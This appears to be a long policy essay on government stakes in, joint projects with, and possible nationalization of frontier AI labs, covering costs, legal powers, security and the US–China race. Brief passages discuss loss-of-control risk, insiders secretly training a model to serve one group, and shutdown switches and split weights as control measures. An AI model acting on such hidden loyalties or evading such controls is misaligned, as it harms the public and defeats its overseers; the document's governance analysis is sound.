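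Government stakes could also lead to favoritism. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) argues that Trump was demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. David Sherman of io.net, a cloud-computing company, told Axios that a stake would give one lab the government's endorsement while smaller developers struggled to get chips.

OpenAI's answer was to have all the leading labs give the government the same percentage stake. That would stop one lab from buying an advantage over the others, but it would not protect a startup outside the group. Congress could meet the objection better by setting a single rate for every company above a certain size. Axios expects that a deal would need legislation anyway, because the labs have no CHIPS Act grants to convert into equity.

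The gifts to Trump Accounts follow no such rule. Each donor decides whether to give, how much and when, and can see that the administration welcomes the gifts. Anthropic's founder agreed to give while the company was fighting the Pentagon's designation in court, and SpaceX earns billions of dollars a year from federal agencies. No public evidence connects either gift to a government decision, but a company that gives nothing may reasonably wonder whether officials will hold that against it.

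## Proposals for a government project to build AGI

Share purchases, gifts and guarantees leave frontier labs competing for customers. A government AGI project would aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The state would direct the project and pay for much of it, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. Most published plans would still hire private companies to build the models, and several would let those companies sell the results.

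### Five designs

The best-known forecast of a government AGI project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would see superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a military matter. The leading labs would then merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

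The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) in November. The report's first recommendation is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

Researchers have since developed other versions. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines how to make AGI development under direct US government control safer, but takes no position on whether the government should take that control. Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, bases the newest design, *What an international project to develop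 AGI should look like* (2026), on Intelsat, the organization that governments founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites.

| Design | Who would pay | Who would own it | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Congress | Perhaps a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and the government | The government |
| Review Commission | Congress, through multiyear contracts | Not specified | The executive branch |
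| Belfield | US and allied governments, companies and investors | A public-private partnership | The US government, after consulting the others |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Presumably the US government | Presumably the US government | A board of experts on safety, and elected leaders on strategy |
| Forethought | Member governments and outside investors | Shareholders, with 52 percent for the United States | Member governments, voting by shareholding |

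The Commission did not say how much the project would cost. One of its members, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to consist of contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also relied on contracts with industry.

The Commission asked for two specific powers. The first was broad authority and funding for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, which would give labs firmer and longer orders than Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon did. The second was a "DX" priority rating, which would require suppliers to fill the project's orders before almost all others.

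Aschenbrenner also expects contracts rather than outright nationalization, in an arrangement like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The core research team of a few hundred people would move to a secure site. Once the most dangerous period passed, the companies would develop civilian products, much as Boeing used what it learned from bombers to build the 707 airliner.

Belfield models his proposed AI partnership on the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States developed with several allies and a lead contractor, Lockheed Martin. Allies that contributed more money got more of the technology and earlier deliveries. He acknowledges that the program is notorious for delays and cost overruns. The AI partnership would start with a pilot, in which the members commit to buying the next generation of chips, train one frontier model and then decide whether to pay for a larger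 cluster. They could abandon this more easily than a project funded by a single enormous appropriation.

He also compares his partnership with a purely private effort and a purely American one on seven criteria. He ranks the partnership first on five of them, including safety and legitimacy, but second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and he doesn't claim they are conclusive.

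Forethought's design is the most detailed. Eight other founding members, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would together hold 15 percent of the shares. The project would reserve 10 percent for all countries that follow its rules and sell the remaining 23 percent in stages to pay for later training runs. It would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work.

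The members would expect a return on their shares, so this project would need revenue. An earlier Forethought paper, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), argues that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. The project would still have less reason to hurry than today's labs, because it would have no competitor among its members and could delay an AI model without losing customers to someone else.

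### What it would cost

The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US annual output at its peak, and NASA's spending during Apollo peaked at 0.8 percent. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI by Berg and Ho (2025), converts those shares into about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in today's economy. The table compares these amounts with private spending, including Nvidia's latest quarterly results, which Xinhua reported in November 2026.

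| Spending | $ billions a year |
|---|---|
| SpaceX's AI division, at its July–September 2026 rate | 66 |
| Manhattan Project at its peak, as a share of today's output | 122 |
| OpenAI's November 2025 infrastructure commitments, averaged over eight years | 175 |
| Apollo at its peak, as a share of today's output | 244 |
| Nvidia's worldwide data center sales, at the latest quarter's rate | 431 |

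The private figures overlap, since labs and cloud companies spend much of their money on Nvidia's chips. But they show that sums as large as the historical ones are now common. One lab's commitments average more per year than the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending.

Federal spending is about $7 trillion a year, so even a project on Apollo's scale would take only about 3.5 percent of it. Congress could fund that if it wanted to, but it is much less clear that the money would put the project ahead of private companies.

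Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 how much computing such a project could buy. They assumed it would spend $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware, and that each year's chips would deliver 30 percent more computing per dollar than the previous year's. If all of those chips were used to train one model for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations.

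For another estimate, the two researchers projected Nvidia's sales forward and assumed that the government pooled nearly all the AI chips in the country, equivalent to about 27 million of Nvidia's H100s. This gave about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their overall estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, which is about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and 500 times the largest training run at the time they wrote.

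Spending has since overtaken parts of this estimate. In mid-2025, Berg and Ho valued all the hardware for training AI in the United States at about $99 billion. Nvidia now sells about $108 billion of data center equipment worldwide every three months. Berg and Ho expected American AI hardware to cost an average of $230 billion a year. If American buyers take 60 percent of Nvidia's sales, they are paying it about $258 billion a year, which is more than Apollo's peak. The estimate's date is also becoming harder to meet, because a project that began now would have only one year to buy hardware before the end of 2027.

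The similarity of the two estimates suggests that a project would gain less from new money than from pooling chips that companies were going to buy anyway. Berg and Ho calculate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four or five times as much compute and let training runs reach a given size about a year sooner. But the labs could no longer use the pooled chips to serve customers. If the project used nearly all of them for 100 days, the labs would lose most of their income for that period and would presumably want the government to replace it.

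Costs are also still rising. Forethought's 2026 design cites a trend that would bring the cost of the largest training run to $1 trillion by the end of the decade, about four times Apollo's peak year. Forethought acknowledges that governments might find it politically difficult to spend that much on one project.

Belfield doubts that the US government would pay for an AGI project alone. Successive administrations refused to borrow trillions for clean energy and instead used limited public money to attract private investment. He expects the same with AI, because companies and investors already want to fund it and excluding them would only raise the government's costs. On his account, the expectation of commercial profit would help finance the government's project.

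### Secrecy, clearances and control of chips

Officials hid the Manhattan Project's budget from Congress and even from the vice president. An AGI project could hardly be kept that secret, because the largest cluster Berg and Ho describe would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Aschenbrenner, who supports tight security, thinks Congress should know about the project and the Senate should confirm its senior officials.

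A project could still keep its methods and its models' weights secret. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them has a working copy. Belfield writes that to protect the weights from another government, researchers might have to work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones or ordinary office software such as Slack. They would also need permission to attend conferences abroad, and investigators would ask about their finances and drug use. Foreign employees might have to leave.

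He expects such rules to slow research and make hiring harder. A lab that was alone in adopting them would fall behind its competitors, so he thinks labs will adopt them only if the government requires every lab to.

Most of the designs also limit what private labs could train on their own. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act might let the president direct chips to the project, leaving too few for anyone else to build a frontier model. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the act grants that power, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

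In Belfield's plan, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to it alone. The partnership would resell older chips to licensed companies. Private developers could still train smaller models or adapt the partnership's. Under Forethought's proposal, member countries would agree by treaty to ban frontier training outside the project. If chips were scarce, the Commission's DX rating would make private labs wait for theirs, but it would not ban private training.

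Under any of these rules, a lab could keep its name, its staff and some of its customers, but it could no longer build a better model than its rivals and charge for it, which is how it earns most of its money now. Even a lab that never joined the project would therefore depend on the government for access to chips or for a license to sell the project's model.

### Protecting the models from theft

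*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. If China can copy the finished model, the United States gains little from having paid to build it first. Aschenbrenner considers this risk reason enough for a government project, because no private company could withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third level of RAND's five-level security scale. That level would probably stop organized criminals and disloyal employees, but only the top levels are meant to stop a capable state.

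Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) replies that the government could protect several labs, or require each of them to meet a high security standard. The companies would have a strong financial reason to comply. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but it would also be a more valuable target and might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew larger than the labs it replaced, it could also have more people and buildings to protect.

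The reply is persuasive, though limited. The security problem is a good reason for the government to provide guards, vetting and intelligence support to the labs, but a much weaker reason to merge them. That protection would also cost far less than the compute.

### Racing and safety

A merger would end the competition that gives each American lab a reason to release models before it has finished testing them. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer got ahead. A single project could set one threshold for stopping without the risk that a competitor would ignore it.

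Her own proposals show what a lab could do if it didn't depend on sales to pay for compute. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but longer halts would need approval from more senior people. The researchers would have to present evidence that a model was safe before training it, after the main phase of training, before using it internally and before giving it new permissions. A board of independent experts, with legal powers from Congress, would vote on each step, and approval would require more than a simple majority. A commercial lab could adopt the same rules, but every month of delay would cost it revenue.

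Forethought argued in a 2024 note that the benefit of ending competition between labs is smaller than it looks, because regulators could slow all the labs at once. Competing companies also examine one another's models for faults and publish safety research to look responsible, and they would have less reason to do either after a merger. Teams inside a single project might also race each other.

The more serious problem is that a government project could have its own reason to hurry, since its supporters want to beat China. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged the risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it may become possible to train a much more advanced model before anyone can show that it is safe, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. Officials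 who had asked Congress for $244 billion a year to win a race would find that pause hard to defend at the next budget hearing. Her board's legal powers would help, but Congress could still cut off its money or change the law.

State funding would remove the pressure to sell but not necessarily the pressure to be first. The benefit depends on whether the government wants the project to be careful, and the Commission's recommendation describes the project as "dedicated to racing."

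### Concentrated power

Forethought's 2024 note tentatively concludes that merging the Western AGI projects into one would do more harm than good, mainly because it would give too much power to too few people. The merged project would have no Western competitor, so it could keep its best models to itself without losing sales to a rival. Its leaders would also work closely with the president. Someone inside might secretly train the AI to serve a particular person or group, and fewer outside experts would be able to detect it.

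In their dispute, Anthropic and the Pentagon could each stop doing business with the other. In a merged project, researchers who objected to a military use could still resign, but no company could refuse the contract, and the Pentagon would have no other frontier supplier if the project's models fell short.

Aschenbrenner answers that private development also concentrates power, and in people nobody elected. He thinks the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He argues that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for centuries, while the special governing arrangements at AI labs collapsed the first time they were tested.

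That is a fair criticism of leaving superintelligence to one company, but Forethought prefers several regulated companies, which can check one another and the government. It also asks what would make a government project obey its checks and balances once it was powerful enough to ignore them. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly argues that an AI powerful enough to give the United States an advantage over every other country would give whoever ran it a similar advantage over Congress, the courts and the voters.

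Forethought's 2026 design is meant to solve this with hardware. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country would have switches to shut them all down, and each country would hold part of the encrypted weights. Releasing a model or changing its basic goals would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. These protections are stronger than a promise, but the United States could still decide most other questions alone. It would also have to agree to let its allies switch off its most important technology. The proposal tentatively presents an international project as the best feasible option.

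### Provoking China

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual argument for a government AGI project is self-defeating. Supporters say that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps including the ability to disable its enemies' nuclear weapons. If China believes this too, it has to regard an American project as a threat to its survival. It would then have a reason to strike the data centers or chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons before the project finished, and hope that the war stayed limited.

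They see only three ways to avoid that danger. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing. The United States might keep the project secret, but the project's size makes that unlikely. Or China might believe that it could win, in which case the United States could not be sure of winning.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) describes a world in which such threats keep every country's AI development slow. Each country would hold back because its rivals could sabotage its project, a situation the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that this would be stable, because each country would need to be able to see and reach its rivals' projects. The arrangement also conflicts with the security argument for a government project, because China could not check the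 progress of a site that its spies could not enter.

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to frontier AI development. They compare the risks of an American national project with those of lightly regulated private development. In their ratings, the project lowers the risk of misuse by terrorists and others from high to low, but raises the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule from medium to high. They rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both cases.

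One supporter, Belfield, replies that a partnership with allies would frighten China less than an American project, because the United States would struggle to secretly persuade all of them to join a surprise attack. The political scientist James Fearon, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung 2026), thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, China has less reason to attack, but the United States also has less reason to build the project, since much of the case for it rests on the military advantage that countermeasures would reduce. Rendall et al. also point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can start a war.

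A government project could also speed up the race with China. China might respond by merging its own labs, and the American lead would stay the same or shrink. Forethought acknowledged in a 2024 note that the opposite could happen. If pooling compute gave the United States a much larger lead, it could slow down at the most dangerous stage without losing that lead, and China might not have enough advanced chips to keep up.

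The case for an American project depends heavily on what China is already doing. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American project could start the race it was meant to win. Kuiken thinks the United States should assume that China may be further ahead than American intelligence agencies know. He was discussing DeepSeek, but the success of a privately funded lab is weak evidence that Beijing has a project of its own.

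Katzke and Futerman think the two countries could agree not to race. They argue that each would prefer that neither raced and would race only if it expected the other to, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Inspections could then remove the reason for racing. Katzke and Futerman believe inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That seems optimistic while labs train their frontier models on the same kinds of chips they use to answer customers' questions. A separate government project would be easier to identify, and Belfield suggests that his partnership could eventually host inspections.

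### Whether a single project is inevitable

Aschenbrenner says he is mainly predicting that the government will take charge, whether or not it should, and concludes that it had better start early. Forethought's 2024 note disagrees, arguing that rising costs will reduce the number of frontier labs, but not necessarily to one. If, for example, developing AGI costs $500 billion and brings in $1.2 trillion, two companies could each pay the full cost, split the revenue equally and still make $100 billion apiece. The government could also protect its interests through defense contracts and regulation without merging the labs.

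Aschenbrenner expected a government AGI project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, so it is too early to say he was wrong. President Trump talks about AI as a race, and in September 2026 he declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his administration has promised to win by removing "unnecessary regulatory barriers," which would help the private labs rather than replace them.

The Genesis Mission has $5 billion in federal commitments, about 4 percent of what the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost today, and its published goals do not include building AGI. The Pentagon has spread its classified AI work among more suppliers instead of merging them. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic was the government's most forceful step toward controlling frontier AI in 2026, but it provided no money for compute.

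## Nationalizing the existing labs: legal powers and price

The US government could also take over an existing lab, and it could control the company without owning it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. Most of the government's current powers leave shareholders as the owners. Those powers cost little to use, but the lab would still need customers to pay for its compute. If the government owned the lab outright, it would be responsible for the lab's bills, and buying Anthropic alone would cost about $2.2 trillion.

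### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for the Korean War. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February, but the administration apparently dropped the idea in favor of the supply-chain designation, according to Lawfare.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers in Title I of the act. One lets the government put its orders first, so a lab would have to serve the Pentagon before its other customers. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in the journalist Spencer Ackerman's newsletter Forever Wars, notes that the Clinton administration used the act in 2001 to prop up PG&E, a California utility, by requiring gas suppliers to keep serving it. PG&E still went bankrupt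 that April.

The other power goes much further. The president can make a company accept a contract and can allocate its goods and services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War but has rarely used the power since.

Lawyers disagree about whether the government can demand a product that a company doesn't make. Some agencies say it can, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, says Congress would have to authorize this clearly. Even under Baker's reading, the government might get Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits, because the model itself would be the same. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation tends to favor the government on this point. Making Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards would look much more like ordering a new product. It would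 also raise an unsettled First Amendment question, since a court might treat training decisions as expression.

A company that ignored an order could face criminal penalties, so Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and sued immediately. The threat could be useful to Hegseth even if he would have lost that case.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing real hardship in the civilian market. A House bill that passed committee 41–0 in April would go further and limit these powers to declared emergencies. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) that using the act against American companies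 would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it.

The act is about to expire. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the deadline from September 30 to December 11. It was part of a stopgap bill that became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A lab could not plan its finances around orders under a law that Congress has extended by only ten weeks.

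### Soft nationalization

Some analysts expect the government to add controls one at a time, through export licenses, contract terms, security rules and staff vetting, until it can direct a lab's most important decisions without buying the lab. They call this soft nationalization and expect full ownership only as a last resort. The Pentagon's any-lawful-use term and the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic are both controls of this kind.

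Adam Thierer gives an example from another industry in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Trump administration used its special share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and the company has to cover the plant's losses.

Each control needs its own legal basis. Export law covers foreign users, and a contract term binds only a company that wants the contract. The government also cannot legally use these powers to punish a company for its speech, as Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case. But the government usually doesn't have to compensate owners for regulation, even when it costs them a great deal, so regulating a lab is far cheaper for the government than buying it.

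Soft nationalization could be the worst arrangement for a lab's finances. The state would limit what the lab could sell and to whom, but the lab would still have to pay for its next model from sales.

### Conservatorship and the rescues of 2008

A conservator runs a company in place of its board while the shareholders keep their shares. In September 2008 a federal regulator took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac this way, under a law Congress passed weeks earlier. The Treasury promised to cover their losses in return for senior shares and the right to buy 79.9 percent of their common stock for almost nothing.

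The two companies kept doing business throughout. They drew about $191 billion from the Treasury and later paid it about $300 billion in dividends, so the rescue made money for taxpayers. Officials had described the conservatorship as temporary, but it was still in place 17 years later.

The same month, the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG $85 billion and demanded a 79.9 percent stake. Shareholders sued, and in 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Fed had no authority to take the stake but awarded them nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court later held that the shareholders had no right to bring the claim. A government can therefore get a failing company very cheaply, particularly if its owners have no better offer.

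Existing conservatorship laws cover financial firms such as banks and mortgage companies, so Congress would need to write a new law for AI labs. It would also have to decide when the government could step in. Insolvency is the usual trigger, but Anthropic had $131 billion in cash before it went public. A law that let officials take over a solvent lab because its models were dangerous would be much easier to challenge as a seizure of property.

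A conservator would also need cash on the first day to pay for compute if the lab's customers had left. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could survive on a promise of Treasury funding because they had mortgage income.

### Seizure with and without Congress

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in June that he could not do so without authority from Congress. The owners got their mills back, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

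Title II of the Defense Production Act then let the president requisition property. Truman had not used it, and his lawyers told the Court that its procedures were too slow. Congress let Title II lapse the next year. The newsletter Forever Wars acknowledges that what remains of the act may not allow outright nationalization, so it suggests that a congressional staffer slip Title II back in.

President Wilson had a firmer legal basis when he took over the railroads in December 1917, because a 1916 law gave him that power in wartime. Shareholders kept their companies, and Congress guaranteed each railroad a yearly payment equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government raised freight rates by 28 percent in 1918, but its costs rose faster. By the time it returned the railroads in March 1920, it had lost roughly $1 billion.

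The railroad formula would work badly for a lab. Railroads had steady profits, so past income was a reasonable guide to what their owners were giving up. Anthropic lost money for most of the past three years, so under the formula its shareholders would receive little or nothing for a company that investors value in the trillions. A court would almost certainly require the government to pay more.

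### The duty to pay

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation." Courts normally set the amount at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time of the taking. For a listed company, the share price is the obvious starting point.

The government could not save much by paying only for a lab's computers and offices. During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry in Omaha, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the government owed the owners for their customer routes as well as the building and machines. Two years later the Court made the government cover losses at a coal mine that officials had seized to prevent a strike.

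The government would also have to pay compensation if it copied a lab's models without taking the company, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that the Constitution protects trade secrets as property. The copied models would soon be out of date unless the government also had the staff and compute to train their successors.

A law professor argues in a post at Reason (2026) that Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take half the stock of the big AI companies would violate the Fifth Amendment. In a close precedent, the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a federal program could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47 percent in one year, without compensation. But Sanders calls his transfer a tax, and courts rarely treat taxes as takings. The plan's legality would probably depend on whether judges accepted a demand for shares as a tax.

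Ackerman wants to pay the owners nothing. A court could agree to that only if a lab were worth nothing or almost nothing. Courts generally disregard a fall in value caused by the planned taking, so officials could not announce a seizure, wait for the shares to collapse and then pay the lower price. But a takeover might cost much less if it followed years of restrictions imposed for other reasons.

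### What Anthropic would cost

Anthropic was valued at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, November 19, with its shares 17 percent above their offer price. Fortune reported that the shares were about 45 percent above the offer price by December 4, which implies a value of about $2.17 trillion. The February figure below comes from Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026).

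| Company and date | Value ($ billions) | Share of yearly federal spending (about $7 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 380 | 5% |
| Anthropic, November 19, 2026 | 1,750 | 25% |
| Anthropic, December 4, 2026 | 2,170 | 31% |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 852 | 12% |

The price of Anthropic has risen more than fivefold since Hegseth made his threat. Part of the increase is cash that investors have put into the company since then. The government would get that cash, probably more than $200 billion, along with the business, so the net price would be just under $2 trillion.

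The founders' special share would keep them in control even if the government bought shares on the stock market. The government would need their consent or an act of Congress to take control.

Taking one lab would also leave its rivals in private hands. In June, the Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* put half the equity of the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion. Sanders's office expects the half share he proposes to be worth $7 trillion. The two estimates presumably cover different companies, but doubling them gives a full price of $5 trillion to $14 trillion, or eight months to two years of federal spending.

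The government would almost certainly borrow the money. At 4.5 percent interest, $2.17 trillion of debt would cost about $98 billion a year, which is not far below the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending, scaled to today's economy. The government would own a valuable company that it could later sell, but the company would lose much of its value if the government took Claude off the market.

The state would also inherit Anthropic's compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. If these fall due evenly over ten years, which is only a guess, they come to $80 billion a year, not including salaries. Customers now more than cover the company's operating costs. Without them, the state would have to pay the $80 billion as well as the $98 billion in interest, or about $178 billion a year.

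That is nearly as much as the $200 billion that Congress spends on all research and development, according to *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). A lab with no customers would need fewer chips, but the government would still owe the rent unless it could sublet the capacity or negotiate an end to the contracts.

### Whether a state-owned lab would keep its customers

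The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company founded in 1933, now covers its costs by selling electricity, which shows that a state-owned business can support itself through sales. Private utilities sued to stop it and built "spite lines" to keep rural cooperatives from forming, according to Fortune (2026). In 1939 the authority and local governments bought out the main private power company in Tennessee for nearly $80 million.

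The Tennessee Valley Authority's other purchases were less fair. More than 15,000 people had to leave their homes for its Norris Dam. Landowners received some compensation, but sharecroppers and tenant farmers got nothing. Compensation law protects property owners, so a government that took over Anthropic would have to pay its shareholders but not workers who had lost their jobs to Claude.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders propose a similar model for AI. They would split OpenAI and Anthropic each in two, turning the research side into national laboratories under Congress and the computing side into regulated utilities that charge users a fee. The fees would pay for answering customers' questions, but Congress would have to pay for training new models unless it set the fees high enough to cover that too.

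Customers can replace Claude with ChatGPT or Gemini far more easily than they can replace their local power company. Foreign companies might leave a lab owned by the US government, since several countries are already trying to rely less on American AI. Some American customers would also hesitate to send confidential documents to a federal agency. To keep these customers, a state-owned lab would have to release competitive models about as quickly as its private rivals, so it would still face much of today's commercial pressure.

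If the state withdrew the models from the market, it could take as long as it wanted to test their safety. But Congress would have to pay the full $178 billion a year, and millions of people would lose a product they use.

The staff could leave in either case. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, raises the problem of tacit knowledge, the skill that researchers have but never write down. Buying a lab's shares wouldn't oblige its employees to stay, and paying fair value for their stock would make many of them rich enough to quit. Schneier and Sanders would nevertheless cut pay to civil service levels and let anyone who objects go elsewhere. That might work if the whole industry had collapsed, but while private labs are hiring, the government would probably lose many of the lab's staff.

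### The public argument

Some industry leaders have raised the possibility of nationalization. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Altman as saying it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project." Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, warned that companies that both eliminate white-collar jobs and refuse to help the military should expect the government to take their technology.

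Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. He cites a bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would have regulators block any model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to harm up to 50 people, which is a hostile reading, because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. He is more convincing when he says that people outside the labs cannot tell whether the companies are building something that could kill everyone or exaggerating to impress investors.

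In an earlier newsletter, Ackerman imagined using the Defense Production Act to set contract prices "just pennies shy of confiscatory" once the AI bubble burst, and adding justices to the Supreme Court if it got in the way. Many readers thought he wanted a bailout. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the labs' owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it." He sees nationalization as a contest over sovereignty that the public must win, using the Defense Production Act.

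The act would give that power to the president and the Pentagon. Forever Wars even envisages the military with operational control of the data centers. The Pentagon, as a customer, rejected Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance. Ackerman wants socialists to win elections and use the power differently, but the next administration would inherit it too.

Schneier and Sanders would wait for the market to fail before nationalizing the labs. They argue that models lose their value within months, that the leading ones are nearly interchangeable, and that Chinese developers give similar ones away. If investors gave up on the labs, the public could rescue their useful work and run it openly, without advertising or a race to AGI. Anthropic listed on the stock market three months later, so investors seem far from giving up. Their plan is still the cheapest form of nationalization, because the state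 would buy after a crash.

The socialist magazine Jacobin published arguments for and against nationalization in July. *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public built AI collectively and should own it, and that any bailout should come with public ownership. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going beyond Senator Sanders's half share. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) objects that AI is a weapon of "class war from above," which employers use to make labor cheaper, and that a new owner would not change this. This objection is strongest against the utility model, because a state-owned lab that depended on fees would keep selling the same software to the same employers.

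Thierer opposes every version of government ownership, including the minority stakes that OpenAI and the Trump administration discussed. He argues that people learn what works when many companies are free to try and fail, and that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago. Under government ownership, he says, officials would choose which methods and companies to support, and companies would compete for political favor. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who found that regulators come to protect the companies they depend on. President Carter put Kahn in charge of the agency that set airline routes and fares, and Kahn concluded that it had to be abolished.

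Kahn's experience is a good argument against Schneier and Sanders's regulated utilities. Thierer's point about unknown newcomers is weaker at the frontier, where a company now needs tens of billions of dollars to compete. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and general regulation, which would leave the labs reliant on customers and investors.

Thierer's most serious warning is that people increasingly get information from AI models, and a government that owned the models could decide what they say about the government. He points to the head of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war. Anthropic was able to sue the government for retaliating against its speech, and it won in California. A government-owned lab would have no independent owners to bring such a case.
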